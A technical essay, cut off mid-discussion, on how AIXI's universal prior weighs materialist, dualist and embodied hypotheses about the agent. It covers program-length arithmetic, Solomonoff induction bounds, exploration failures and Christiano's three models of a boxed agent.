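# How much weight AIXI's prior gives to materialist hypotheses about the agent, and whether rival hypotheses can outweigh them

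## AIXI, its prior, and what counts as a materialist hypothesis in it

AIXI is a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It combines Ray Solomonoff's 1964 method of prediction with the standard rule of decision theory, which is to take the action with the highest expected payoff. Solomonoff's method can predict any sequence that a computer program could have produced. It keeps every program that fits the data so far and gives shorter ones more weight. AIXI starts with no knowledge of the world it acts in. It weighs every computable explanation of its experience by simplicity, shifts that weight as evidence arrives, and uses the result to choose its actions.

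No computer can run AIXI exactly, so researchers use it as a limiting case. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the best-understood formal limit of machine intelligence. The paper calls AIXI optimal in the sense that it collects the most reward on average across all computable worlds, with simpler worlds counting for more, though it does not collect the most in every world.

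In AIXI's materialist explanations, the agent's body and computation are part of the physical world, and a blow to the hardware changes what the agent does next. In others, the agent's choices or experience are outside the physical world. Critics and defenders of AIXI have argued since the early 2010s about how its belief divides between the two kinds. Their stock example is an agent that regards its own computer as just another object in the room and might drop an anvil on it to see what happens. The division depends largely on how many bits it takes to write each explanation down.

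### What AIXI does at each step

At each step $t$, AIXI sends its surroundings an action $a_t$ and receives a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation $o_t$ and a reward $r_t$. The observation might be a camera frame, and the reward a number that a human operator types in. In *The Problem with AIXI*, a dialogue on the forum LessWrong, Bensinger (2014) describes a Cartesian barrier that only sensory bits and action bits can cross. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, compare AIXI to a person playing a video game, who watches the screen, presses the buttons, and does not suppose that the game is simulating him. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant use the same comparison in *Embedded Agency* (2019) and call such agents dualistic. The label fits the interface but does not determine what AIXI believes, because a program on the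 other side of the interface can describe any computable world, including one that contains a computer much like AIXI's own.

An environment is one hypothesis about what lies on that far side. It is a program that takes the agent's actions as input and produces percepts, and the notation $\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$ stands for the probability that environment $\nu$ produces the percepts $e_1,\dots,e_t$ when the agent takes the actions $a_1,\dots,a_t$. The double bar deserves attention. Actions stand to its right, as things given, and an environment assigns no probability to them. A hypothesis therefore gains nothing by predicting what AIXI will do and loses nothing by being unable to. (A joint prior, which predicts actions along with percepts, behaves differently.)

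AIXI does not pick one environment. It mixes them all:

$$\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) \;=\; \sum_{\nu} 2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$$

Here $K(\nu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program for $\nu$, and $2^{-K(\nu)}$ is the prior weight of $\nu$, so each extra bit halves the weight. These weights form the universal prior, or Solomonoff prior. Troiani and Murfet (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, trace it to Occam's maxim to prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data and Epicurus's maxim to keep every hypothesis that fits. Program length depends on the reference machine, the universal Turing machine that runs the programs. Leike and Hutter argue in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) that the choice of machine can affect AIXI indefinitely.

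We can also write the same prior as a sum over individual programs, each with weight $2^{-\text{length}}$, instead of over probability distributions. Troiani and Murfet point out that some of these programs are deterministic, with bits that specify a machine and its data, while others are samplers, which read a machine's code and then use the remaining bits as coin flips. The two sums agree up to a constant factor, and Wyeth and Hutter give the version with actions. A world with chance in it has no special advantage or handicap, because a fair coin flip halves the weight whether it appears as a probability of one half inside $\nu$ or as one more bit of program.

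Evidence enters by Bayes' rule. After a history of actions and percepts before step $t$, the posterior weight of an environment is

$$w_t(\nu) \;=\; \frac{2^{-K(\nu)}\,\nu(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})}{\xi(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})}$$

The numerator is the environment's prior weight times the probability it assigned to the percepts the agent received. A deterministic environment's weight drops to zero after one wrong prediction, while an environment that spreads probability over several possible percepts loses weight gradually.

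It remains to choose an action. With a planning horizon at step $m$, AIXI takes

$$a_t \;=\; \arg\max_{a_t}\sum_{e_t}\;\cdots\;\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_t+\dots+r_m)\;\xi(e_{1:m}\,\|\,a_{1:m})$$

The formula is easiest to read from the inside out. For every history that could lead up to the last step, AIXI finds the last action with the highest expected reward. It then finds the best action at step $m-1$, given that the last one will be the best, and so on back to the present. The nested maxima are based on the assumption that at each later step the agent will again choose the best action, with its full record of the past intact. This assumption has drawn much of the criticism. An environment cannot alter the formula, but it can make the later choices irrelevant, as in one of the examples below.

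### Programs that fall silent

AIXI sums over a class of environments called the lower semicomputable chronological semimeasures. Each term in the name reflects what programs can and cannot do.

A quantity is lower semicomputable if some program can produce better and better underestimates that converge to it, even if the program gives no bound on the remaining error. One example is the probability that a program run on random bits prints a given string. We can raise our estimate each time we find another input that makes the program print the string, but more such inputs may turn up at any time.

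A semimeasure is a probability assignment in which the probabilities of all possible next percepts can add up to less than the probability of the history so far. The missing probability comes from programs that print percepts for a while and then run forever without printing another. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example with two actions, 1 and 2, where the reward equals the number of the action. Each time the agent picks 2, the interaction ends with probability one half. If the reward at step $t$ is weighted by $2^{-t}$, always choosing 1 is worth 1 and always choosing 2 is worth only 2/3, because the missing probability contributes no reward. The missing probability can be interpreted as the chance that the interaction stops, or as ignorance about what comes next, because the hypothesis makes no further predictions. Under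 either interpretation, AIXI cannot exclude such hypotheses in advance, since no algorithm can determine which programs will keep producing percepts forever.

"Chronological" means that a percept may depend on past and present actions and never on later ones. The formal condition combines this with the leak:

$$\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) \;\ge\; \sum_{e_{t+1}} \nu(e_{1:t+1}\,\|\,a_{1:t+1})$$

and it must hold for every sequence of actions separately. The sum runs over percepts alone, in keeping with the rule that environments do not predict actions.

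Genewein and colleagues assume that a Turing machine can simulate every physical process that uses finite resources. They call this a widely accepted conjecture and mention Roger Penrose as a dissenter. If it holds, AIXI's hypothesis class contains every physically realisable environment, including those with living, thinking creatures, so a material world is among its hypotheses. The weight of that hypothesis depends on how long a program it takes to turn such a world into a stream of percepts.

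### How a program encodes a world

An environment takes the agent's actions as input and returns percepts. A simulation of physics only computes the state of a universe from one moment to the next, so it needs additional rules connecting it to the agent's actions and percepts. Paul Christiano's essay *AIXI and Existential Despair* describes an agent running on a computer in an indestructible box, with one wire, W1, carrying signals in and another, W2, carrying signals out. In one model of this agent's experience, the universe follows physical law, the agent's percepts are whatever appears on W1, and the signal on W2 is whatever the agent outputs.

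Each part corresponds to a piece of code. The physics program simulates physical law and the initial conditions. The read-out rule, which some writers call a bridge rule, picks out the part of the simulated world that supplies the percepts, here the voltage on W1. The splice rule replaces whatever the simulated physics would have produced at the agent's output port, here W2, with the agent's actual actions.

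Christiano supposes that, given a description of the universe, another 10,000 bits suffice to define the signals on the two wires, and regards even that as optimistic for the agent's control over W2. The number is a guess, but the reasoning is sound, because specifying a location in a large universe takes many bits. One commenter on the essay added that a model which ignores the agent's outputs must still locate W1. Every hypothesis that draws percepts from a physical world needs a read-out rule, but only those that let the agent's actions in from outside also need a splice rule. A commenter on Bensinger's dialogue, itaibn0, similarly argued that any program to which AIXI gives weight must treat one chunk of its universe as special, because that chunk has to match AIXI's inputs and actions.

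With invented lengths, the arithmetic looks like this.

| Environment | Physics program | Read-out rule | Splice rule | Total | Prior weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P: full physics, agent's actions spliced in | 500 bits | 60 bits | 40 bits | 600 bits | $2^{-600}$ |
| Q: cruder physics, agent's actions spliced in | 480 bits | 60 bits | 40 bits | 580 bits | $2^{-580}$ |
| R: full physics, agent's actions ignored | 500 bits | 60 bits | none | 560 bits | $2^{-560}$ |

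Only the odds between hypotheses matter here, not their absolute weights, which are tiny. Before any evidence, the odds depend only on the difference in length. Q is 20 bits shorter than P, so the prior favours it by $2^{20}$ to 1, about a million to one. Suppose Q omits a law of nature, and so assigns probability 1/2 to certain bits of the percepts that P predicts correctly with certainty. Each such bit doubles the odds for P. Twenty of them, less than three bytes of data, bring the two level, and after thirty P leads by 1,024 to 1.

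R is 40 bits shorter than P, so its prior weight is about a trillion times greater. Data can also reverse this advantage, but only if the two environments assign different probabilities to the percepts AIXI actually receives. If the simulated physics in R already drives the output port exactly as AIXI does, the two environments always assign those percepts the same probabilities, and R keeps its advantage.

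Sums of this kind call for caution because nobody knows the real lengths, and because the lengths of the parts can simply be added only when the parts share no code. A program that locates a computer's input wire already contains much of the code needed to locate the output wire, which is why the table lists the splice rule as shorter than the read-out rule.

### Three things called materialism

People who ask whether AIXI can be a materialist may have any of three claims in mind:

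- (a) The percepts come from a physical world.
- (b) A physical object in that world computes the agent's behaviour, and damage to the object changes what follows.
- (c) "I am that object."

Claim (a) requires only a physics program and a read-out rule, so P, Q and R all satisfy it. Bensinger has doubted whether even this much is available. In the comments under *The Problem with AIXI*, he wrote that a Cartesian agent's hypotheses all concern its own internal states and their possible causes, so it cannot directly represent a world without itself in it. The commenter Cyan, a practising Bayesian statistician, answered that this confuses predictions with hypotheses. The predictions are about the input tape, but the hypotheses are programs that model whole universes, and those universes can lack the agent. Cyan seems to be right, since the physics program in P computes the far side of the moon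 whether or not any percept contains information about it.

P nevertheless fails claim (b). Its simulated world may contain a computer that looks like AIXI's hardware, but the splice rule overwrites whatever that computer sends to the output port. Corrupting the computer's memory would therefore not change the AIXI actions that arrive at the port. An environment like P is a dualist hypothesis because the agent's choices depend on no physical object in the simulated world, even though everything else in it obeys physics. An environment that satisfies (b) is an embodied hypothesis.

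AIXI's class can contain embodied hypotheses even though every environment takes the agent's actions as input, because a program can ignore its input. R ignores it from the start. In the same thread in 2014, the commenter V_V described a more useful case, a program that simulates a world and splices in AIXI's actions up to and including the present one. After that, the program ignores AIXI and passes control to a subroutine called AGENT, which is part of the simulated world and runs on hardware there. Suppose that AGENT will earn a reward of 1 at each of the next hundred steps if left intact, and nothing if an anvil lands on its hardware. Under this hypothesis, AIXI's present action is the last that matters. Dropping the anvil leads to a total reward of 0 and leaving it alone leads to 100, so the hypothesis favours leaving it alone. AIXI's formula still maximises over later actions, but this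 changes nothing because the program discards them.

V_V's program answers a strong criticism from Bensinger, who had written in the dialogue that AIXI does not know that its future behaviour depends on a changeable material object that holds its memories, and that this notion "isn't even in its hypothesis space". The program expresses that notion as an environment, so it is in the hypothesis space. The program is odd in that it describes a world that is dualist until the handover and embodied afterwards, and must contain the number of the step at which the change occurs. That number can take about 20 bits for a step near the millionth. V_V also asked how AIXI would come to give such programs high weight in a world where some mistakes are irreversible, but did not settle the question. V_V suggested that humans manage it through a mixture of inborn expectations and teaching.

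Cole Wyeth, roughly summarizing a conversation in a later comment on Bensinger's post, reports that Hutter thinks the anvil will not be a problem in practice. On this view, an agent with a camera can see its own hand holding the pen and read what it has written, and so learn how its own machinery works, possibly except for the component that generates its actions and records them. P can include a hand, a camera and a power supply as ordinary physical things that can break, and P differs from an embodied hypothesis only in how it treats the component that generates the actions.

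### Physical and indexical hypotheses

Claim (c) is of a different type because it is indexical, meaning that it is about which thing in the world one is. A map can show every street and person in a city and still lack a "you are here" marker.

Bensinger drew the distinction in reply to Cyan, who had objected that if naturalistic reasoning is a computer program, AIXI's class contains it by definition. Bensinger granted much of this. AIXI can simulate human scientists, so its class includes a simulated reasoner that takes a reductionist view of itself. But he argued that no hypothesis in the class represents AIXI as "me", the one doing the hypothesising. He wrote that "AIXI can entertain every physical hypothesis, but not every indexical hypothesis." V_V's AGENT program was a reply to this statement.

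The reply accounts for AIXI's conduct but not for the thought "that object is me". Under the AGENT program, AIXI has a reason to protect a physical object without having that thought. AIXI's formula evaluates a possible action by feeding it to each program as input, and a program can either use the input, as P does at the output port, or discard it, as R does. Neither amounts to the idea that the object is carrying out this very deliberation, so that a different choice would mean the object had computed something different. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent for whom that idea is unavoidable, because the agent is part of its environment and its action is one more fact about that environment. They regard it as unclear what "choosing" then means, which suggests that the gap in AIXI's class is hard to fill by adding a few more programs.

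AIXI can still have some indexical beliefs, meaning beliefs about where it is in the world. *The Problem with AIXI* describes a rigid "bridge axiom" that equates AIXI's percepts with the program's output, and no evidence can revise it. This is correct about the outermost step, but the read-out rule inside the program also links the physical world to percepts, and that rule can vary. For example, if there are identical robots in two laboratories, two environments can describe the same physical world with the same physics program but take AIXI's percepts from different robots' cameras. AIXI can weigh both environments by length and learn which is right by seeing the sign on the laboratory door. It can therefore learn where its percepts come from, but no environment identifies its deliberation with anything located there.

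In his answer to Cyan, Bensinger also accepted that AIXI's class contains simulated naturalists, but he wrote that they seem unlikely to get a reasonable prior probability. This shifted the dispute, because once both sides accept that embodied hypotheses are in the class, they have to argue about program lengths.

### Computable souls and an uncomputable agent

Whether a hypothesis in AIXI is materialist depends on what its program makes the agent's behaviour and experience depend on. Every hypothesis is a program, because AIXI's definition allows only computable environments (in the weak sense of lower semicomputable). This does not commit AIXI to computationalism, the view that a mind is a computation, because the definition also allows environments with souls. For example, a program could contain a physical universe and, outside that universe, a separate record of someone's memories and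 character. The record would receive the view from a body's eyes while the body lives and the view from somewhere else afterwards. The fact that a Turing machine can run this program shows only that the soul follows rules.

The soul that fits AIXI most naturally needs even less code. P does not contain the chooser, which sits at the other end of the input channel. Since environments need not predict actions, this soul adds only the bits of the splice rule to P, however complicated the chooser may be. An embodied hypothesis needs no splice rule, but it must produce the agent's behaviour itself. Unless its physics already produces the right object, its program must also specify that object.

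A materialist hypothesis in AIXI's class cannot fully describe the agent, because AIXI is uncomputable and the environments in the class are computable. Genewein and colleagues note that AIXI therefore lies outside its own class of environments, so it cannot consider that it is embedded in a world or that a world contains another AIXI. *Embedded Agency* describes the agent as made of a more powerful sort of stuff than the environment. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, have since built priors over universes that do contain the agent.

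Embodied hypotheses in AIXI's class can therefore include only a computable substitute for AIXI. V_V acknowledged that the AGENT subroutines would be approximations of AIXI, weighted by their complexity. How damaging this is depends on whether the agent is the ideal AIXI or a real machine that approximates it. Every embodied hypothesis misdescribes the rule by which the ideal AIXI acts, but the error reduces a hypothesis's weight only if it affects the percepts the hypothesis predicts. A real machine is a computable object in what is presumably a computable world, so the full AIXI would have a correct hypothesis about it, but the machine itself might not. For example, AIXItl, Hutter's computable variant, considers only programs up to a fixed length and running time, and AIXItl itself exceeds those limits.

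Neither agent can hold an exact model of itself, but materialism probably does not require one. Xia, the fictional defender of AIXI in Bensinger's dialogue, observes that mathematicians routinely reason about uncomputable things, and that a brain can think about a galaxy without containing one. Similarly, a commenter replying on *AIXI and Existential Despair* says that they cannot simulate a human being but can still learn a model in which human behaviour results from physical law, and use it to make predictions.

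## A law that has always held against a law that is about to fail

Program length sets the odds between two hypotheses before AIXI has seen anything. It is easiest to see how observation changes those odds in a world with no physics and no agent to locate. Suppose each percept is a single bit that AIXI's actions don't affect, and every bit so far has been 0. One hypothesis is "always 0". Its rival is "0 until step $n$, then 1", where $n$ is a particular future step.

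Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, writes two such programs in Python. Printing endless zeros takes two lines, a loop and a print command. Printing ten zeros followed by endless ones takes several more, because the program needs a counter, a test of the counter and a second print command. Neth compares the pair to Nelson Goodman's riddle about emeralds. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and someone has already observed it, or blue and nobody has. Every emerald seen so far fits both "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue". On an ordinary reference machine the program without the switch is shorter, but Neth points out that on a suitably "gruesome" machine the program with the switch is shorter. No machine can do this for every switching date $n$, because at most $2^k$ numbers can have shortest descriptions of $k$ bits. A machine that gives a few switching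 dates short programs still needs long programs for almost all the others.

### How observation moves the odds

To compare two environments $\nu$ and $\rho$, divide the posterior weight of one by that of the other. The mixture $\xi$ appears in both weights and cancels:

$$\frac{w_t(\nu)}{w_t(\rho)} \;=\; 2^{\,K(\rho)-K(\nu)}\;\cdot\;\frac{\nu(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})}{\rho(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})}$$

Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, split the odds in the same way. The first factor, the prior odds, never changes. The second, the likelihood ratio, changes only when the two environments assign different probabilities to the percept that arrives. A percept that has probability 1 under both environments leaves the odds unchanged, however much it matters to the agent in other ways.

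The table gives the odds in favour of "always 0" against each of three rivals over a long run of zeros. The lengths are invented.

| Rival of "always 0" | Extra length | Odds at the start | After 100 zeros | After 1,000,000 zeros | After 1,048,576 zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each bit is 0 with probability 0.99 | 10 bits | $2^{10}$ | $2^{11.4}$ | $2^{14{,}510}$ | $2^{15{,}214}$ |
| Bit $t$ is the remainder when 2 divides $t(t+1)$ | 12 bits | $2^{12}$ | $2^{12}$ | $2^{12}$ | $2^{12}$ |
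| 0 until step 1,048,576, then 1 | 15 bits | $2^{15}$ | $2^{15}$ | $2^{15}$ | rival has zero weight |

The rival in the top row gives each zero a probability of 0.99, where "always 0" gives 1, so it loses about one bit of weight for every 69 zeros. The loss is slow but never stops, so it eventually exceeds any head start in the prior. A deterministic rival that predicted a 1 at any of these steps would have lost all its weight at that step.

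The program in the middle row always prints 0, because one of $t$ and $t+1$ is even. It agrees with "always 0" on every possible percept, so no percept can reduce its 12-bit disadvantage. (The two programs count separately if the prior sums over programs, but if it sums over environments, they are a single environment whose weight is set by the shorter program.) The prior odds are also permanent when two programs describe different worlds that produce the same percepts, as environments P and R can.

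The switching rival makes the same predictions as "always 0" until step 1,048,576, so a million zeros don't change the odds between them. At that step the rival predicts a 1, and the observation will rule out one of the two. The hypothesis that experience survives the destruction of the agent's body has the same form, since it agrees with its competitor until the body is destroyed.

A million zeros in a row rule out the hypotheses that switch within the first million steps, but they are not evidence against a switch at step 1,048,576. The weight of the eliminated hypotheses passes to the survivors in proportion to the weight each already has, so each new zero slightly raises the posterior weight of both "always 0" and the switch at step 1,048,576. AIXI grows more confident in the law because fewer rivals remain, but the ratio of each remaining rival's weight to the law's weight stays the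 same.

### The chance that the law fails at a given step

Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, works out how much probability the surviving exceptions carry. Let $M$ be Solomonoff's mixture for a sequence that the predictor only watches, let $x_n$ be the symbol that actually comes at step $n$, and let $\bar x_n$ be a different symbol. Then

$$2^{-K(n)} \;\stackrel{\times}{\le}\; M(\bar x_n \mid x_{<n}) \;\stackrel{\times}{\le}\; 2^{\,2Km(x_{1:n})-K(n)}$$

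The crosses mean that each inequality holds up to a constant factor. $K(n)$ is the length of the shortest program that prints the number $n$, and $Km(x_{1:n})$ is the length of the shortest program whose output begins with the data up to step $n$. For a run of zeros, $Km$ is a small constant, so the two bounds agree up to a constant factor. After $n-1$ zeros, the predicted chance of a 1 at step $n$ is about $2^{-K(n)}$.

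The lower bound comes from wrapping any program that has printed the data so far in a routine that runs it, counts its output, prints the wrong symbol at step $n$ and halts. The wrapper contains $n$ and a fixed amount of code, so the wrapped copy has about $2^{-K(n)}$ times the original program's weight. Every surviving program has such a copy, and together the copies hold a share of at least about $2^{-K(n)}$. The argument works for any law, and it carries over to AIXI's environments because a wrapper can pass the agent's actions to the program inside.

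The upper bound uses the fact that the law can first fail at only one step, so the probabilities of it first failing at each step add up to at most 1. A program that contains the law can approximate these probabilities from below. Up to a constant factor, no such assignment of probabilities gives any whole number $n$ more weight than $2^{-K(n)}$. The length of the law enters the exponent here because the program contains the law, and it enters again when we divide by the probability of the data so far.

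This doubling makes the upper bound weak for complicated laws. For a 500-bit law, the bound is $2^{1000-K(n)}$, which exceeds 1 for every $n$ that a program can describe in fewer than 1,000 bits. Hutter's result therefore proves that the doubt is about $2^{-K(n)}$ only for simple laws like "always 0". For anything like real physics, it proves only that the doubt is at least that large.

Hutter lists two facts that let us estimate $K(n)$. First, a program can always encode $n$ as its binary digits plus a count of them, which takes at most about $\log_2 n + 2\log_2\log_2 n$ bits plus a constant. Second, most $n$ have no description shorter than $\log_2 n$ bits. A number like $2^{20}$ is an exception, because a program only needs to contain the number 20 and the instruction to raise 2 to that power.

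| Step $n$ | Bits to describe $n$, leaving out the constant | Predicted chance of a first exception at $n$ |
|---|---|---|
| $2^{20}$ = 1,048,576 | about 9 | about 1 in 500 |
| A typical 20-bit number | 20 to 29 | between 1 in a million and 1 in 500 million |
| $2^{1000}$ | about 17 | about 1 in 130,000 |
| A typical 1,000-bit number | 1,000 to 1,020 | between $2^{-1000}$ and $2^{-1020}$ |

The constant matters for the smaller numbers. If the instruction to raise 2 to a power took a dozen bits, those bits could offset much of the difference between the first two rows, but not the gap of nearly a thousand bits between the last two.

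Hutter admits that these spikes look odd, since the predictor "fears doom on day $2^{20}$ more than on a comparable random day". He defends them by citing the software failures that people expected on 1 January 2000 and the doubling of cells in an early embryo. He adds that an observer often does not know how long a sequence has been running, and averaging over the possible starting points smooths the spikes away. This averaging helps AIXI less when a rival hypothesis places its exception at a particular step in AIXI's own count, which AIXI knows exactly.

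Laplace's older rule treats each sunrise as a draw with an unknown fixed chance of success, and gives all values of that chance equal prior density. After 1,826,213 sunrises (5,000 years), it puts the chance of no sunrise tomorrow at 1 in 1,826,215. But it gives no weight to the exact law that the sun always rises. After $n$ successes, the chance of $k$ more in a row is $(n+1)/(n+k+1)$ under this rule, which falls to zero as $k$ grows, however large $n$ is. The universal prior gives "always" a positive weight from the start, so AIXI's confidence that the zeros will continue for ever can approach certainty.

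### Why doubt about the distant future fades so slowly

After $t$ zeros, the probability AIXI gives to the law ever failing is, up to a constant factor, the sum of $2^{-K(n)}$ over all future steps $n$. The sum over all whole numbers is at most 1, so the sum over future steps must shrink to zero as $t$ grows, though it does so more slowly than any computable function that shrinks to zero.

The reason is that some enormous numbers have very short descriptions. Let $f$ be any computable function that falls steadily to zero, however slowly. For each whole number $k$, a program can search for the first step $n_k$ at which $f$ is below $2^{-k}$. However late that step is, the program needs only the code for $f$ and the number $k$, which takes about $\log_2 k + 2\log_2\log_2 k$ bits. Between $n_k$ and $n_{k+1}$, $f$ is below $2^{-k}$, while the exception at $n_{k+1}$ may still occur and has a much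 larger weight. For $k=100$, $f$ is below about $10^{-30}$, while the exception's weight is roughly 1 in 4,500, apart from a constant factor that depends on $f$. As $k$ grows, the weight of the exception at $n_{k+1}$ eventually exceeds $f$ whatever that factor is.

*Prefix and plain Kolmogorov complexity characterizations of 2-randomness* (2013) puts this in terms of series. Up to a constant factor, the remainder of the sum of $2^{-K(n)}$ after any step is at least as large as that of any convergent computable series. *Random semicomputable reals revisited* (2011) shows that, for the slowest-converging computable series, the number of terms before the remainder drops below $2^{-m}$ grows at least as fast as a busy beaver function of $m$. That function is roughly the longest time that any halting program of $m$ bits can run, and it grows faster than any computable function.

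Jan Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), states a slow bound of this kind for the error at every step. This cannot be right as stated, because such errors would add up to infinity, and the thesis itself proves that their total is finite. At a typical step the chance of an exception is tiny. It is the sum of these chances over all later steps that shrinks slowly, and most of that sum comes from rare dates that are simple to describe and often very distant.

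Near step one million, the chance of a first exception within the next thousand steps is at most about one in a thousand, ignoring constant factors, unless those steps include a simple number. AIXI can therefore soon plan on the law holding for the next week, even while it continues to doubt that the law will hold forever. Hutter notes in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) that predictions converge even over an unbounded horizon, though perhaps slowly, and he expects reasonable speed if the horizon grows slowly.

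### How many mistakes AIXI can make

Suppose the true process is deterministic and its shortest program has $K$ bits. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* gives a short argument that a predictor that uses the universal prior and always guesses the most probable next symbol will be wrong at most $K$ times. The prior always gives the data a probability of at least $2^{-K}$, because the true program alone contributes that much. Whenever the guess is wrong, the symbol that occurred had a probability of at most one half, so the probability of the whole history falls by at least half. More than $K$ wrong guesses would therefore push that probability below $2^{-K}$, which is impossible.

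When the true process $\mu$ involves chance, even a predictor that knows it will make mistakes, so Hutter compares probabilities instead of counting wrong guesses. Solomonoff's bound then takes the form

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbf{E}[h_t] \;\le\; K(\mu)\,\ln 2$$

where $h_t$ is the squared Hellinger distance, a measure of how far the mixture's probabilities for the next symbol are from the true ones. The number of steps at which they differ by more than a given amount is at most proportional to $K(\mu)$. Leike's thesis also has a version for wrong guesses. If $K(\mu)$ is 1,000 bits and a predictor that knows $\mu$ makes a million mistakes, the universal predictor makes at most about 76,000 more on average.

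These results imply that a true rule of 1,000 bits needs at most 1,000 bits of evidence to overtake its rivals, if a bit of evidence means a factor of two in the likelihood ratio, like each of the twenty factors that brought environment P level with the shorter Q. A bit of evidence differs from a bit of data, since a year of video that two rules predicted equally well contains no evidence for one over the other. The bound also doesn't limit when AIXI makes its last mistake, which could be at step ten or at step $2^{1000}$.

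The total bound can be far larger than the number of errors we should expect. Hutter imagines a sequence that repeats one picture forever, where the picture takes a million bits to describe. The total bound allows about a million errors, though anyone would expect the same picture again after seeing it a few times. A second bound covers only the errors still to come after $n$ observations. It replaces $K(\mu)$ with the length of the shortest program for $\mu$ on a machine that already has the data, plus $K(n)$. After one picture, that length is a small constant. A predictor can therefore make few further errors in an environment with a long physics program once the percepts contain most of what the program has to specify.

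### Actions that AIXI never takes

When AIXI acts instead of only observing, the same guarantees hold along the sequence of actions it takes. Leike's thesis proves that AIXI's estimate of the value of its own policy converges to the true value (on-policy value convergence). Its estimate for a policy it doesn't follow may stay wrong forever, because AIXI receives no percepts from actions it doesn't take.

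Suppose AIXI has two buttons and 100 steps left. Button A has always given a reward of 0.5, and AIXI has never pressed button B. Under one hypothesis, pressing B once brings a reward of 1 at that step and every later step. Under the other, it brings a reward of 0 at all those steps. If the odds are 4 to 1 in favour of the second hypothesis, the expected total reward is 50 for staying with A and 20 for pressing B (one fifth of 100). AIXI presses A and receives the 0.5 that both hypotheses predicted, so the odds remain 4 to 1. It faces the same choice at the next step with one step fewer to benefit, so it never presses B, even if the first hypothesis is true.

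Whether AIXI tries B depends on how bad a mistake would be. If the pessimistic hypothesis predicted only that B gives a reward of 0 whenever AIXI presses it, AIXI could try B once and go back to A if it got 0. That plan is worth $0.8 \times 49.5 + 0.2 \times 100 = 59.6$, which is more than 50, so AIXI would try B. As Genewein and colleagues explain, AIXI explores when it expects the information to increase its reward, and stops once it is certain enough about its environment. AIXI is therefore least likely to test hypotheses that predict permanent harm. Martin and colleagues give a case in which AIXI always avoids a cliff and so never changes its odds on whether the jump would be fatal.

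Meulemans and colleagues describe an extreme version, the "dogmatic prior", which puts a high weight on an environment that gives no reward ever again after any departure from a chosen policy. If that policy yields a tolerable reward, AIXI follows it indefinitely, even when a better one is available. The problem extends beyond such priors. *AIXIjs* (2017), which accompanies a software demonstration of such agents, states a theorem that no agent of AIXI's type is certain to approach optimal behaviour in every computable environment. Leike's thesis contrasts AIXI with knowledge-seeking agents, which ignore reward, act only to gain information, and do learn the value of actions outside their own policy.

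Which of the three patterns in the table of rivals a pair of hypotheses follows therefore depends partly on what AIXI does. Two hypotheses may make opposite predictions about pressing B and still behave like the pair that agrees on everything, because AIXI never presses it. The same can happen with two models of physics that differ only in what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

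## Physics that takes the agent's outputs as input against physics that computes them

Two programs can simulate the same physics and differ only in where the signal at the agent's output port comes from. In environment P the agent's actions replace that signal, while in environment R the simulated computer produces it. In a 2011 LessWrong comment thread, Tim Freeman and Wei Dai argued about which kind of program AIXI would come to favour. Freeman disputed the claim by Dai and others that AIXI cannot properly understand its own body. Dai replied that if a short program computes AIXI's universe, the simplest environment that fits AIXI's history is presumably that program plus code that injects AIXI's actions at its physical output port and extracts percepts at its input port. This environment predicts that AIXI's actions and percepts will continue even after an action that destroys its body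 but spares the ports.

Freeman replied that learning would make the injection code superfluous. An AIXI that had seen enough of its own machinery, or had learned enough physics, would find that its outputs follow from physical law, so an exception at the output port would only make a hypothesis longer. Dai objected that AIXI weighs environments, which take actions and return percepts, and that it would exclude any candidate without the injection code from its expected utility calculation. Freeman agreed that a candidate needs some way to handle its input, but saw no need to inject outputs that the candidate could already compute. Dai then refined the objection, saying that without the injection code all actions have equal utility, so the environment doesn't affect AIXI's decisions.

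Freeman was right that a program that computes the agent's outputs can be shorter, because it does not need the injection code. It also stays in AIXI's class with its full weight, because a program may ignore its input. But Dai was right that such a program cannot favour one action over another. Freeman had two further arguments, and neither works as he put it. He said that even partial knowledge of its own hardware would let AIXI encode its outputs in fewer bits, but an environment never has to encode the actions. (The saving would count under a joint prior, such as the one Wyeth and Hutter study.) He also said that a universe with a very short program could not contain anything as complex as an implementation of AIXI. The real obstacle to a physical AIXI is that no program computes it, not that it is too complex, since short programs can produce very complicated objects if they run for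 long enough, and the universal prior does not penalize running time.

### Christiano's three models

In December 2011, *AIXI and Existential Despair* drew an alarming conclusion from the same two facts. Christiano's agent, A, is an approximation of AIXI, and it runs on the boxed computer with the input wire W1 and the output wire W2. He assumes that the laws and initial conditions of the universe have a short description, which A can infer. He also pretends at first that A can carry out perfect Solomonoff induction even though it is a physical computer. He then compares three models of A's experience:

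- Model 1: A's outputs go onto W2, everything else (including A's computer) follows physical law, and A receives the signal on W1.
- Model 2: The universe ignores A's outputs, everything follows physical law, and A receives the signal on W1.
- Model 3: The same as Model 2, except that if A ever outputs 0011011000111010100, its next percept contains a large reward.

Models 1 and 2 have the same structure as P and R. In Model 2, W2 is intact and the simulated computer puts on it exactly what A outputs, so the two models agree on every percept A actually receives. A commenter under *AIXI and Existential Despair* misread Model 2 as correct only when someone has cut W2, and objected that the models therefore can't both be perfect predictors, since Model 1 is correct when W2 is intact. Elsewhere in the comments, Christiano describes the models as functions. If $y$ is A's output, Model 1 is a function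 $f_1(y)$ that uses $y$ to work out A's inputs, and Model 2 is a function $f_2(y)$ that ignores $y$ and recomputes it from physics. The functions agree at the $y$ that A outputs and disagree at other values, but A never receives the percepts that would have followed those values.

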